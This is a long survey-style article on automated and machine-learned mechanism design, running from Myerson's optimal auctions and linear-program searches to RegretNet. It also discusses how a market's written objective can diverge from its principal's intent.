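# Automated and Learned Mechanism Design and the Ownership of an AI-Designed Market's Objective

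## Mechanisms, principals and objectives

Mechanism design is the branch of economics and game theory that studies how to write rules for people who pursue their own interests and know things the rule-writer does not. Auctions are the standard example, and taxes, votes and employment contracts raise the same problem. Mechanism designers start with a desired result and look for rules that would bring it about, whereas most economics takes a market's rules as fixed and studies what will happen under them. Leonid Hurwicz posed the problem as a search for rules in papers published between 1960 and 1973, and in 2007 he shared the Nobel prize in economics with Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson for this line of work. Since 2002, computers have done a growing part of that search. According to *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (Novikov, 2026), learning AI systems became in 2023 designers of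 mechanisms as well as participants in them.

*Universal Representation of Generalized Convex Functions and their Gradients* (2025) used machine learning to search for the selling rules that earn a seller the most. The seller has several goods that cost nothing to hand over, and one buyer whose value for each good could be anything from 0 to 1. On average, selling each good separately at a price of 0.5 earns 0.25 per good, and no rules can earn more than 0.5 per good, because the buyer would then do better to stay away. The learned rules earned more per good as the number of goods grew, and they combined selling goods separately with selling them together. A person set the goal of earning the most and described the buyer, but the method found this combination. It remains a question whether setting the goal makes the resulting market's aim the seller's own, and what would show that it no longer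 was.

### Private information and truthful rules

A mechanism is a set of rules that turns what participants report or do into an outcome and payments. The principal is the person or body whose aim the rules are meant to serve, such as the seller in an auction, or a government or its public in a tax system. The principal's difficulty is that participants have private information. When a painting is auctioned, for example, each bidder knows what it is worth to her, but the seller does not. Economists call what she knows her type, and they usually assume that the seller has at least a probability distribution over her possible types.

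Myerson (1981), in *Optimal Auction Design*, imposed two conditions on any workable auction. Because the seller cannot force anyone to take part, no bidder may expect to end up worse off for joining (individual rationality). Because the seller cannot stop bidders from lying, no bidder may expect to gain by reporting a false value (incentive compatibility). In the weaker, Bayesian form of incentive compatibility, the truth is a bidder's best report on average if the others are truthful. In the stronger form, strategy-proofness, the truth is best whatever the others do.

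The revelation principle makes the search for rules manageable. For any set of rules and any equilibrium that bidders reach under it, there is a mechanism in which each bidder reports her type, truth-telling is an equilibrium, and everyone gets the same expected payoff as before. The new mechanism computes the move each bidder would have made under the old rules and makes it for her, so she gains nothing by lying if the others report truthfully. A designer can therefore search among functions from reported types to an allocation and a list of payments, instead of among all conceivable games, and a computer can do this search.

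### One item and two bidders

A seller has one item and two bidders, whose values for it are independent and uniform on [0,1]. In a second-price auction, the higher bidder wins and pays the other's bid. Each bidder does best by bidding her true value, whatever the other bids, because her bid affects whether she wins but not what she pays. When both do so, the seller collects the lower value, which averages 1/3.

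The seller can earn more by sometimes refusing to sell. Let r be a reserve price, the lowest price the seller will accept. With probability 2r(1 − r) exactly one bidder is above r, and she pays r. With probability (1 − r)² both are, and the price averages r + (1 − r)/3. Adding these up gives an expected revenue of

1/3 + r² − (4/3)r³,

which peaks at r = 1/2, where it equals 5/12.

That calculation only finds the best second-price auction. Myerson proved that in this setting no auction of any kind earns more, and the tool he used is now called the virtual value:

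φ(v) = v − (1 − F(v))/f(v),

where F(v) is the probability that a bidder's value is at most v, and f is the corresponding density. One can see where it comes from by thinking about a single buyer and a posted price p. If the seller lowers p by a hair, she gains some sales at p, in proportion to f(p), but gives up that hair of revenue on every sale she would have made anyway, in proportion to 1 − F(p). Per extra sale, the net gain is p − (1 − F(p))/f(p). So the virtual value is what the seller really gets from serving a buyer of type v, once she has paid for the discount that higher types can claim by pretending to be v.

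Myerson showed that the expected revenue of any feasible auction equals the expected virtual value of the winner, less whatever bidders with the lowest possible values expect to gain. The seller should leave those lowest types with nothing, give the item to the bidder with the highest virtual value, and keep it if every virtual value is negative. (This is the rule when φ rises with v; otherwise it needs a correction.) For the uniform distribution F(v) = v and f(v) = 1, so

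φ(v) = v − (1 − v) = 2v − 1.

This crosses zero at v = 1/2, which is the reserve price. The formula does not depend on the number of bidders, so the reserve is the same with one bidder or fifty. As a check, the higher of two uniform values averages 2/3, so without a reserve the winner's virtual value averages 2 × 2/3 − 1 = 1/3, as it should.

The reserve is good for the seller and bad for everybody else:

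| | No reserve | Reserve of 1/2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seller's average revenue | 1/3 | 5/12 |
| Bidders' average gain, both together | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Total value created | 2/3 | 7/12 |
| Chance that the item stays unsold | 0 | 1/4 |

A public body that wants the item to go to whoever values it most should use the left-hand column, and a private seller who wants revenue should use the right-hand one. Both columns describe truthful auctions with the same bidders and the same distribution, and they differ only in their objective.

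The two objectives diverge more when bidders differ. Suppose one bidder's value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the other's between 0 and 2. Their virtual values are 2v − 1 and 2v − 2. If the first bidder values the item at 0.8 and the second at 1.2, their virtual values are 0.6 and 0.4, so a revenue-maximizing seller gives the item to the first bidder, who values it less. Handicapping the stronger bidder in this way discourages her from understating her value.

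### Two or more items

With two goods, the theory gives few general answers, even for a single buyer. Suppose she values each good independently at 1 or 2, with equal chance. Sold separately, each good earns at most 1 on average (a price of 1 always sells, and a price of 2 sells half the time), so the pair earns 2. Sold only as a bundle at a price of 3, the pair sells three times out of four and earns 2.25 on average. Shah uses the same situation in a university lecture, *CSC304 Lecture 12*, to show that running Myerson's auction separately for each good is no longer optimal.

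Bundling is not always optimal either. The best rules sometimes include lotteries, in which the buyer pays for a chance at a good, and sometimes require an infinite menu of them. Optimal revenue can even fall when buyers value the goods more. For one buyer with independent uniform values on [0,1], the "Straight-Jacket Auction" is proven optimal for up to six goods and conjectured to be optimal for more.

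Work in the last two years has solved more cases of this problem, but not the general one. *Hallucinating Flows for Optimal Mechanisms* (Mertzanidis and Terzoglou, 2025) gave the first explicit optimal auction for any number of bidders and goods when every value is one of just two numbers. That auction is truthful only in the weaker, Bayesian sense. In October 2026, *Optimal Multi-Item Auctions with I.I.D. Values* (Liu, Liu and Wang, 2026) did the same for strategy-proof auctions and found that lotteries add nothing in that case. It also proved that the problem becomes #P-hard once the number of possible values can grow, even with one buyer and two goods. (#P-hard means at least as hard as counting the solutions of combinatorial puzzles such as subset-sum, for which computer scientists do not expect any fast method to exist.) This hardness result applies even to the easiest version of the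 problem, where all values are independent and identically distributed. Nobody has found a general recipe yet, and one that is also quick to compute very probably does not exist.

A seller can settle for a simple mechanism. *On the Power of Determinism in Multi-Item Auctions* (Giannakopoulos and Hahn, 2026) proves that with one buyer and independent values, the better of selling every item separately and selling them all as one bundle always earns at least 1/2.5, or 40%, of the optimal revenue. The previous guarantee was 1/5.2, or about 19%. The paper also gives a case in which the better of the two earns only 1/2.19, or about 46%, of the optimum. Sharper proofs could therefore raise the guarantee only slightly, and a seller using these rules could still lose more than half of the optimal revenue.

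The alternative, which made automation attractive, is to have a computer search for the best rules for each particular case. A linear program with variables for every possible combination of values grows quickly. With k possible values per good, n bidders and m goods, there are k^(nm) combinations, or a million for ten values, three bidders and two goods. Neural networks avoid listing every combination by representing the rules as a function. *Duality for Optimal Multi-Item, Multi-Bidder Auction Design* (Jiang, Parkes and Wang, 2026) still describes the general problem as open, but it computes upper bounds on the revenue of any strategy-proof auction in some small cases where no one has a formula for the optimum. The bound is within 1.8% of the revenue of the best machine-learned auction for two bidders and two goods, and within 3.7% for three bidders and two goods, so the learned rules are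 close to optimal in these cases.

Occasionally, a rule found by automated search is proved afterwards. *Selling Multiple Items to a Unit-Demand Buyer via Automated Mechanism Design* (2025) concerns a buyer who wants only one of several goods. Automated search suggested when a seller should charge a single price for all of them, and a proof followed. But a seller can use such rules without waiting for a proof, and then she knows mainly that they scored well on the objective she supplied.

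### Intended, written and effective objectives

"The objective" of a market designed this way can mean three things. The intended objective is what the principal wants the market to achieve. The written objective is the formula, score or instruction given to the designing system (the solver, trained network or language model that selects the rules). The effective objective is what the selected rules promote once people act under them. The three coincide in the two-bidder auction above, where the seller wants money, the formula is expected revenue, and honest bidding yields an expected revenue of 5/12.

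Myerson's own paper contains a small example in which they come apart, with no computer involved. Two bidders each value an item at either 10 or 100, and their values tend to agree: both are low with probability 1/3, both are high with probability 1/3, and the two mixed cases have probability 1/6 each. The following rules maximize expected revenue:

- If both report 100, one of them, picked at random, buys the item for 100.
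- If only one reports 100, that bidder buys it for 100, and the other pays 30 and gets nothing.
- If both report 10, the seller gives the item and 5 in cash to one of them, and 15 in cash to the other.

The auction satisfies both of Myerson's conditions, though he conceded that it looks like "a very strange auction". The payments to and from low bidders act as a side-bet that breaks even for an honest low bidder and loses money for a high bidder posing as a low one. This lets the seller charge the full 100 whenever a bidder values the object at 100, and she earns 70 on average.

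A seller who asked for the auction that earns the most might well object that she never meant to pay people for turning up. If so, her intended objective included a condition that the written one lacked. Myerson calculated that if the seller may never pay bidders, the most she can earn drops to 66⅔.

The effective objective can fail separately. Under these rules honesty is an equilibrium, but so is both bidders always reporting 10, whatever their true values. The seller then gives away the item plus 20 in cash every time. The rules and the formula are the same in both equilibria, and only the bidders' behaviour changes the outcome from 70 to −20. Myerson noted that other payments would make honesty the only equilibrium, but a designer has to think to require this. Novikov describes a Russian school of the subject, the theory of active systems, in which the designer can score rules by either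 the best or the worst equilibrium for the principal. This auction is worth 70 on the first measure and −20 or less on the second. Western mechanism designers have often required only that one good equilibrium exist, which is a more lenient test than scoring by the worst.

The seller's beliefs about the bidders also matter. If she believes that their values run up to 1 when they stop at 1/2, she will set a reserve of 1/2 and sell essentially nothing. Myerson's payment rule keeps bidders truthful even when the seller has the distribution wrong, so her mistake leads to lost sales rather than false bids.

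In all these cases the gap was there from the start. Here, "drift" means that a gap between the intended objective and either of the other two grows during design or use.

### Who supplies the objective

Traditionally in economics, society or the client supplies the objective and the economist finds the rules. Manski (2025), in *What is the general Welfare?*, traces this division of labour to Paul Samuelson, who in 1947 left society to specify the social welfare function, the formula that combines everyone's well-being into one number for a policy to maximize. The economist could then study the consequences of different value judgments, in Samuelson's words, "whether or not they are shared by the theorist". *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) divides the inputs in a similar way, with values determining what counts as welfare and the political, economic and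 physical environment determining which actions are feasible.

This works well enough for a private seller, since revenue is easy to name and measure. It has never worked as cleanly for a public principal. The United States Constitution directs the government to promote the "general Welfare" but does not define it, and Manski points out that neither Congress nor the Supreme Court has clarified it since. Economists have therefore had to conjecture a welfare function. Manski calls his own choices "pragmatic", combining guesses about society's values, evidence about what people prefer, and a concern for tractable formulas. He worries that the functions economists commonly study are remote from people's actual preferences. He also cites a 2018 review by Marc Fleurbaey and François Maniquet, who found that research on optimal taxation often builds in values that the researchers themselves posited.

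An economist working with algebra will favour welfare functions that algebra can handle, even though tractability depends on the method of solution and not on what society values. The technician was therefore already writing part of the objective before any of the work passed to machines, and disputes over whether the objective belongs to its author, its overseer or the people it governs do not depend on AI. Someone with a numerical optimizer can use objectives that no one could have solved by hand, but has to express them as a score the optimizer can compute.

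## Automated mechanism design by search, 2002 to 2016

In 2002, Conitzer and Sandholm's *Complexity of Mechanism Design* proposed using a computer to search for rules separately for each case. Economists had mostly looked for rules that work across a whole class of situations, and had often proved that none exist. According to the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, for example, any voting rule with three or more possible outcomes either makes one voter a dictator or gives some voter, under some preferences, a reason to lie. But the theorem covers every possible set of preferences. A committee that knows roughly what its members might want needs rules only for those possibilities, and good truthful rules may exist for them. The drawback is that the problem has to be solved again for each new case.

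### The linear program

The inputs are a finite list of outcomes, n participants, a finite list of possible types for each participant, the probability γ(θ) of each combination of types θ, and the utility uᵢ(θᵢ, o) that participant i gets from outcome o when her type is θᵢ. Because of the revelation principle, the computer only needs to search truthful rules. Each rule is a large table with one row for each combination of reports. The computer solves for the table's entries, which are p(o | θ), the probability of outcome o when the reports are θ, and πᵢ(θ), the amount participant i then pays.

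The designer supplies an objective g, such as the participants' total utility, and the computer maximizes its expected value:

maximize Σ_θ γ(θ) Σ_o p(o | θ) g(θ, o)

Two kinds of constraint apply to every participant i and every combination θ. Telling the truth must be at least as good as any false report θᵢ′, where θ₋ᵢ stands for what the others report:

Σ_o p(o | θ) uᵢ(θᵢ, o) − πᵢ(θ) ≥ Σ_o p(o | θᵢ′, θ₋ᵢ) uᵢ(θᵢ, o) − πᵢ(θᵢ′, θ₋ᵢ)

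And taking part must be at least as good as staying away, which has a value of zero:

Σ_o p(o | θ) uᵢ(θᵢ, o) − πᵢ(θ) ≥ 0

The probabilities in each row must also be non-negative and add up to 1. The truth-telling constraint as written requires strategy-proofness. Averaging both sides over the other participants' types gives the weaker, Bayesian version. The π terms drop out if payments are impossible. If payments count as a loss to the participants, they also go into the objective.

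Every unknown is multiplied only by known numbers, so this is a linear program, which computers can solve quickly for its size. But the program grows quickly as people or types are added. If each of n people has T possible types, the table has Tⁿ rows and there are about nTⁿ⁺¹ truth-telling constraints. Three people with ten types each need 1,000 rows and 30,000 constraints. The auction with three bidders, two goods and ten values per good has a million combinations of values and needs 300 million constraints.

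The chapter *Automated Mechanism Design* in Conitzer's doctoral thesis gives timings for random cases with four outcomes and four types per participant. Finding the best strategy-proof rules without lotteries took 0.04 seconds for three participants, 8 seconds for four and nearly 12 minutes for five. Adding outcomes slowed the search much less. In the easiest variant, with lotteries and Bayesian truthfulness, a case with a hundred outcomes took under two seconds, while one with eight participants exceeded the 400-megabyte limit on the program's size.

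### Why lotteries make the search easier

A deterministic mechanism uses no lotteries, so every p must be 0 or 1. With this restriction, finding the best rules is NP-complete in most variants, meaning it is as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. *Self-interested Automated Mechanism Design and Implications for Optimal Combinatorial Auctions* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2004) shows where the difficulty comes from with a proof that needs only one buyer.

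One kind of logic puzzle gives statements such as "A is true or B is false" and asks which assignment of true and false to the letters makes the fewest statements true. A puzzle with 100 letters and statements in total can be turned into a sale. Each letter has two goods, such as "A-true" and "A-false" for the letter A, and a type of buyer who would pay 100 for either. Each statement has a type of buyer who would pay 101 for any good that makes the statement true, or for one further good that nobody else wants.

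The seller should sell each letter type one of her two goods for 100, which amounts to setting that letter to true or false. If that good makes some statement true, a buyer of the statement's type can pose as the letter type and buy the good for 100, so the seller cannot charge him 101. She earns the extra 1 only on statements that come out false, so finding her best rules means solving the puzzle.

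With a lottery, the seller no longer has to choose between true and false. The seller can charge each letter type 100 for a coin flip between the two goods. A statement type who poses as a letter type then gets something useful only half the time (leaving aside trivial statements such as "A is true or A is false"). He would pay 100 for a lottery worth 50.5 to him, so the seller can charge every statement type 101.

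This is less help in practice than in theory, because people often won't accept a lottery. Conitzer (2026), in *Open problem*, makes this point and asks whether a computer can quickly find the best deterministic, strategy-proof rules when payments must add up to zero and nobody may end up worse off. That question remains open. Without any payments, finding the best deterministic rules for welfare is NP-hard. If money may leave the group without counting against the objective, the problem is trivial, because the standard Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism (VCG) solves it. VCG picks the outcome with the highest total value and charges each participant for the loss her presence causes the others. The second-price auction is its one-item version.

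### Dividing a painting

In a set of lecture slides, Conitzer, in *Automated mechanism design*, illustrates the method with a divorce. An arbitrator has to decide what happens to a couple's painting. Each spouse is strongly attached to it ("high") with probability 0.2 and mildly attached ("low") with probability 0.8, and only the spouse knows which. Their utilities are:

| | Gets the painting | It goes to a museum | The other gets it | The arbitrator burns it |
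| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | 11,000 | 6,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Low | 1,200 | 1,100 | 1,000 | 0 |

The arbitrator wants to maximize the couple's total expected utility, minus any payments they make. The thesis chapter works through the same case on a different scale, and between them the two sources give these results:

| What the arbitrator allows and requires | Rules that the solver returned | Couple's expected total |
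| --- | --- | --- |
| No payments or lotteries; strategy-proof | The husband always gets the painting | 4,160 |
| No payments or lotteries; Bayesian truthfulness | Museum if both are low, fire if both are high, otherwise the high spouse gets it | 5,248 |
| Lotteries but no payments; Bayesian truthfulness | A random spouse if both are low; fire with probability 0.45 if both are high, otherwise the husband; the high spouse if only one is high | 5,510 |
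| Payments but no lotteries; strategy-proof | The wife gets it for 200 if she is high, otherwise the husband gets it free | 5,688 |

The threat of burning a painting that both spouses love deters them from exaggerating their attachment, which lets the arbitrator give it to the right person the rest of the time. In the second row, a mildly attached husband who tells the truth expects 0.8 × 1,100 + 0.2 × 1,000 = 1,080. If he claims to be strongly attached, he gets the painting when his wife is mildly attached, but it burns when she is strongly attached, so he expects 0.8 × 1,200 = 960. Any outcome other than burning would give him at least 1,000 in the latter case, raising his expected payoff from lying to at least 1,160, more than he gets by telling the truth.

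With payments, the mechanism no longer needs to burn the painting. The rules in the last row amount to offering the wife the painting for 200, and it always goes to a spouse who values it most. VCG also uses payments and is strategy-proof, but it leaves the couple with only 5,136, mainly because it collects far more money from them. Allowing lotteries and requiring only Bayesian truthfulness would not improve on 5,688.

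The solver's rules treat the spouses differently for no reason that either would recognize. The chapter notes that the objective did not include fairness, so the program did not favour a fair solution over an unfair one that scored equally well on that objective.

### Auctions, bridges and the designer's own gain

*Applications of Automated Mechanism Design* (2003) reported the first experiments, which ran such programs on CPLEX, a commercial optimization package. In one test, two bidders each valued an item at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1 with equal probability, and the objective was revenue. The solver returned rules that sell to the higher bidder unless both bid below 0.5, which is Myerson's auction for that case. The solver did not produce his general formula and, as the thesis chapter notes, it "did not invent the question of optimal auction design".

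The solver was also used on cases for which no formula existed. In one case, two bidders want two items. Each item is worth 1 or 2 to a bidder, and a bidder who values both at 2 gets a bonus of 2 for winning both. The best rules earn 3.94 on average, against 2.69 for VCG, partly by leaving items unsold when neither bidder values them highly. Another case refuted the conjecture that a seller of several items can maximize revenue without lotteries. With one bidder, two items and three bidder types, the best rules earn 0.9 with a lottery and 0.825 without one.

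The method also got around an impossibility theorem, as its inventors had hoped. No general mechanism can always build a project exactly when its benefits exceed its cost, raise exactly that cost, and leave nobody worse off. But the solver found rules that do all three for a bridge that costs 6 and is worth 1 or 10 to one person and 2 or 11 to another. The rules build the bridge unless both people report their low value, and they divide the cost according to the reports. They are truthful only in the Bayesian sense. The best strategy-proof rules build the bridge with a probability of only about two thirds when only the second person has a high value.

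The 2004 paper by Conitzer and Sandholm turned to a designer who does not care about the participants at all. Only the objective has to change, to

g(o) + Σᵢ πᵢ(θ),

where g(o) is now the designer's own liking for outcome o and the π's are the payments, which the designer keeps. The participants' preferences still matter, but only because of the constraints. Without the participation constraint the designer could demand unlimited sums.

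Conitzer's slides apply this to the painting. An arbitrator who maximizes his own revenue expects to collect 4,320, and the couple's expected utility is 0, the same as if they had stayed away. When both spouses place a low value on the painting, which happens 64% of the time, he burns it and charges each of them 250. This works like a seller's reserve price because it discourages a spouse who loves the painting from pretending otherwise.

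The arbitrator's expected income depends heavily on how much each spouse values staying away. In the slides, staying away is worth no more than seeing the painting burn, while in the thesis it is worth as much as seeing the other spouse get the painting, which is 1,000 on the slides' scale. In the thesis version, the arbitrator burns the painting in the same cases but has to compensate the couple for it, so his expected income is 2,320. The slides' figure of 4,320 is 2,000 higher because of the different assumption about what spouses get if they stay away.

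The rules these programs find are provably the best for the case as the principal described it and the objective she wrote down, whether that is the couple's welfare or the arbitrator's income. The proof does not show that the description or the objective is right.

### Searching within a family of rules

Since the full table soon becomes too large, researchers began to search smaller families of rules (from 2017, neural networks offered another way to reach larger cases). Likhodedov and Sandholm (2004), in *Methods for Boosting Revenue in Combinatorial Auctions*, started from VCG and added two sets of adjustable numbers. Each bidder i has a weight μᵢ, and there is a bonus λᵢ(b) for giving her the bundle b. The auction picks the allocation that maximizes

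Σᵢ [μᵢ vᵢ(b) + λᵢ(b)],

where vᵢ(b) is her reported value for the bundle she receives. With payments adapted from VCG, truth-telling is each bidder's best choice whatever the weights and bonuses are. The search therefore needs no truth-telling constraints and can concentrate on revenue, which it estimates by drawing random bidders from the prior, the seller's probability distribution over their values.

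Suppose one bidder values an item at between 2 and 3 and her rivals value it at between 0 and 1. VCG charges her at most 1. With equal weights and a bonus of −2 for giving her the item, she wins only if her bid beats the highest rival bid by at least 2, and she pays that bid plus 2. The bonus works as a reserve price for her alone, since she can never get the item for less than 2.

The restricted search must set twice as many bonuses with each extra item, can get stuck at a local optimum, and can't find the best auction if it lies outside the family. Even so, *Automated Design of Revenue-Maximizing Combinatorial Auctions* (2015) reports that this search achieved the highest revenue then known for a deterministic auction with two bidders, two items and uniform values.

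Mingyu Guo and Conitzer also used a restricted family of mechanisms, in their case to return VCG's payments to the participants. When a group uses VCG to decide which member gets an item, the winner's payment normally has to leave the group, because sharing it out carelessly would give people a reason to change their bids. Rebates don't create this incentive if each member's rebate depends only on the other members' bids. A group of five could, for example, pay each member a fifth of the second-highest bid among the other four. With bids of 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, the winner pays 8 and the group gets back 7.2. But if the third-highest bid is zero, the group gets back only 60% of the payment. A linear program can find the linear rebate formula with the best guarantee, which for five people and one item is 11/15 of the payment, or 73%. *Computationally Feasible Automated Mechanism Design* (Guo and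 Conitzer, 2010) presented this kind of restricted search as a general approach.

Public bodies often have objectives that fit no standard formula. When the United States government first planned to auction radio spectrum, it wanted firms to deploy new technology quickly and wanted some licences to go to companies owned by women and minorities. Vorobeychik, Reeves and Wellman (2012) cite this example in *Constrained Automated Mechanism Design for Infinite Games of Incomplete Information*, first presented in 2007, and offer a method for arbitrary objectives. A computer chooses parameter values for a family of rules, estimates how self-interested people would bid under them, scores the result, and tries again. The rules do not have to make truthful bidding the best strategy.

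In one test, two people disagree over a choice, and the higher bidder gets her way and compensates the other. The objective was fairness, which the researchers first defined as a small gap between the winner's average gain and the loser's. The search found that the winner should pay the loser's bid, which gives a gap of 1/9, compared with 2/9 for the only truthful rule in the family searched. The researchers then redefined fairness as a small gap between the two gains in each case, averaged over all cases, and the search returned rules that make the winner pay part of her own bid as well.

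Vorobeychik and colleagues also noticed that a more familiar objective, maximizing total welfare, does not rule out huge payments to bidders. If the auctioneer's money counts as much as the bidders', paying every bidder a billion dollars to attend an auction leaves total welfare unchanged, so a search for maximum welfare could select an auction that does this. They added a minimum revenue to exclude such auctions. This is the same kind of omission as in Myerson's strange auction, but here the designers anticipated it.

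Another of their results shows that the written objective does not fully determine the rules when the search is imperfect. In an auction among spiteful bidders, who dislike each other's gains, a search for maximum revenue found rules that earn revenue of 0.44. A search for the highest sum of revenue and welfare found rules that earn more revenue, 0.52.

### What people still decided

Sandholm's 2003 overview, *Automated Mechanism Design*, lists among the method's advantages that it shifts the burden of design "from man to machine". The machine took over only the solving. In the painting example, people chose the two types, their probabilities and utilities, the value of not participating, and the objective. They also listed the possible outcomes, and the arbitrator could burn the painting only because they had included that option. They decided whether to allow payments and lotteries and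 which kind of truthfulness to require, and those three decisions alone raised the couple's total from 4,160 to 5,688 with the objective unchanged.

In *Evaluation of Automatically Designed Mechanisms* (2003), Jameson, Hackl and Kleinbauer examined these choices by applying the method to ratings, such as those reviewers give conference papers. Averaging the ratings invites manipulation, because a reviewer who thinks a paper deserves a 3 and sees two ratings of 4 can enter a 1 to pull the average down to 3. The solver's truthful alternative for two reviewers was hard to defend, because the result depended on which reviewer gave which rating. If the first gave a 4 and the second a 5, the result was 4, but if they swapped ratings it was 5.

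Jameson and colleagues list five properties that a designer may want beyond a high score:

- Symmetry, so that swapping two people's reports makes no difference. The designer can add this as a constraint.
- Determinism, which the designer can also impose, at the cost of a harder search.
- Equity between the participants. Some definitions fit into the objective and others do not.
- Familiarity, so that people can understand the rules and work out the result themselves. Nobody had a formula for this.
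- Robustness to mistakes about people's preferences. Rules that are truthful for the assumed utilities may reward lying if the real ones differ slightly.

In one case the solver returned probabilities such as 0.9594 and 0.2202, although a coin flip between the two ratings would have scored just as well. In another, with three reviewers, it returned the median, which is truthful, familiar and robust. The objective did not distinguish the good result from the awkward one, so a person had to look at both.

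Sandholm did not think complexity was a serious objection. He argued that participants don't need to understand the rules, as long as they know that taking part and telling the truth is best. That is a good answer if the utilities in the program are correct, but participants can't easily check them, and the program does not make the mechanism robust to errors in them.

Sandholm gave a similar defence of using a prior. Economists often hold to the Wilson doctrine, which says that good rules should not depend on the designer's beliefs about the participants. He replied that a large company knows a great deal about its suppliers and would be silly to ignore it. For revenue he is right, since Likhodedov and Sandholm proved that a truthful deterministic auction that ignores the prior cannot guarantee any fixed fraction of the best revenue. But under Bayesian truthfulness, whether honesty is a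 participant's best strategy can depend on the prior. In the version of the divorce with the museum and the fire, a mildly attached husband gains by lying if he thinks the chance that his wife loves the painting is below 1 in 11.

Jameson and colleagues concluded that the method still requires careful judgment and that designers should compare its results with hand-made rules. With three reviewers and five possible ratings, plain averaging did about as well as the solver's rules on utility and equity combined, even when one reviewer manipulated it. They suggest that a conference chair might reasonably keep the average and delete the lowest rating if reviewers seem to be using it to manipulate the result. The solver could not have produced this rule, because it considers only truthful rules and averaging is not truthful.

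## RegretNet and the auction learned from samples, from 2017

Most earlier searches considered only truthful rules. Dütting, Feng and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning*, removed that limit. They represented an auction as two neural networks, functions with thousands of adjustable numbers called weights. They trained the networks on random bidders by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to the weights to improve a score. During training, the auction can follow any rules the networks can express, truthful or not, and the training gradually removes the gains from lying. Their system, RegretNet, helped to start the field that Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025), in *Deep mechanism design*, call differentiable economics. *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation* (October 2026) still used it as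 a baseline.

### Two networks

Both networks take every bidder's bid for every good as input. The allocation network gives each bidder a score for each good, including a dummy bidder who represents leaving the good unsold. A softmax function then turns the scores for each good into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. The probabilities for each good therefore add up to 1, so the auction can never allocate the same good twice.

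The payment network gives each bidder i a fraction p̃ᵢ between 0 and 1. If zᵢⱼ is her probability of getting good j and bᵢⱼ is her bid for it, she pays

pᵢ = p̃ᵢ Σⱼ zᵢⱼ bᵢⱼ.

Suppose a bidder bids 0.6 for one good and 0.9 for another, and the allocation network gives her the first with probability 0.5 and the second for certain. By her bids, this is worth 0.3 + 0.9 = 1.2. If the payment fraction is 0.7, she pays 0.84, and if her bids were honest she gains 0.36. The fraction never exceeds 1, so an honest bidder never expects to lose by taking part, whatever the network weights are. RegretNet therefore guarantees individual rationality by construction, on average over the auction's random allocations.

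Truthfulness has no such guarantee. A bidder's payment depends on her own bid, so under a network with arbitrary weights she can usually gain by bidding below her true value. For a single buyer, every truthful mechanism can be described as a menu of options with prices, and a network structured as a menu is truthful by construction. *Optimal Auctions Through Deep Learning* (Dütting, Feng and colleagues, 2021), a later overview of the project, explains that no such tractable description was available for several bidders and several goods.

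### Measuring the gain from lying

Without a guarantee, the designers needed a measure of how far an auction is from truthful. They used expected regret, the most that a bidder could gain by misreporting, averaged over random values:

rgtᵢ(w) = E[ max over vᵢ′ of uᵢ(vᵢ; (vᵢ′, v₋ᵢ)) − uᵢ(vᵢ; (vᵢ, v₋ᵢ)) ]

Here w stands for the weights, vᵢ for bidder i's true values, vᵢ′ for a false report and v₋ᵢ for the others' reports. The function uᵢ gives bidder i's payoff, with her true values before the semicolon and the reports after it.

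A bidder's regret is never negative, because she can always tell the truth. If the average regret is exactly zero, nobody gains by lying at any combination of values, except perhaps at combinations that have zero probability. An average slightly above zero is a much weaker assurance, because a few bidders could still gain a lot by lying.

The computer averages over a sample of possible values because it cannot average over infinitely many. The seller therefore needs only examples of bidders, not a formula for their distribution. Dütting and colleagues proved that the error from using a sample shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample's size.

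### One cycle of training

The problem is to maximize expected revenue subject to rgtᵢ = 0 for every bidder. Ordinary gradient descent has no way to impose such a condition, so the researchers used the augmented Lagrangian method, which moves the condition into the score. Training minimizes

C(w; λ) = −(1/L) Σ_ℓ Σᵢ pᵢ(v^ℓ) + Σᵢ λᵢ rgtᵢ(w) + (ρ/2) (Σᵢ rgtᵢ(w))²,

where v^ℓ is the ℓ-th of L sampled combinations of values. The first term is average revenue with a minus sign. The second charges for each bidder's regret at a rate λᵢ, her multiplier. The third adds a charge that grows with the square of total regret, at a rate set by ρ.

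A cycle goes as follows:

1. The computer takes a batch of 128 combinations of values from a stock of 640,000.
2. For each bidder in each combination, it looks for the best lie. It starts from some false report, works out which small changes to that report would raise her payoff, and moves the report that way. It does this 25 times, holding the weights and the other bids fixed.
3. It subtracts her payoff from honesty from her payoff from the lie, which gives her estimated regret.
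4. It shifts all the weights of both networks slightly in the direction that lowers C.
5. After every 100 batches it raises each multiplier by ρ times that bidder's regret. Every second pass through the stock, it also raises ρ.

Training ran for up to 80 passes of 5,000 batches each, adjusting the weights up to 400,000 times and the multipliers up to 4,000 times. The penalty for regret is low at the start, so training mostly raises revenue. The multipliers keep rising as long as regret remains, and training shifts to removing it.

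RegretNet searches for lies by gradient ascent, which can get stuck on a lie that is good but not the best. *Certifying Strategyproof Auction Networks* (2020) criticizes RegretNet's regret figures for this reason. To reduce this risk, Dütting and colleagues searched harder in their final tests, using 1,000 random starting points and 2,000 steps from each.

Another version of RegretNet skips the gradient ascent and takes the best of 100 random lies for each combination of values. It trained about four times faster and did about as well with two goods. With ten goods it left more regret, because 100 random lies cover too little of the possible range.

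### What the learned auctions earned

The researchers first tested RegretNet on five cases with a single bidder and two goods, for which economists had already proved the optimum:

| Setting | The bidder's values | Proven optimum | RegretNet, gradient search for lies | RegretNet, random lies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I | Each good worth 0 to 1, uniform and independent | 0.550 | 0.554 | 0.557 |
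| II | One good worth 4 to 16, the other 4 to 7, uniform and independent | 9.781 | 9.734 | 9.722 |
| III | Both values drawn together, uniformly from the triangle with corners (0,0), (0,1) and (1,0) | 0.388 | 0.392 | 0.392 |
| IV | As in I, but the bidder wants only one of the goods | 0.384 | 0.384 | 0.386 |
| V | As in IV, but each good is worth 2 to 3 | 2.137 | 2.137 | 2.124 |

Regret was below 0.001 in every case except Setting II with random lies, where it was below 0.003. The learned rules also resemble the optimal ones when plotted, but the chance of getting a good rises smoothly where it jumps from 0 to 1 in the optimal auction.

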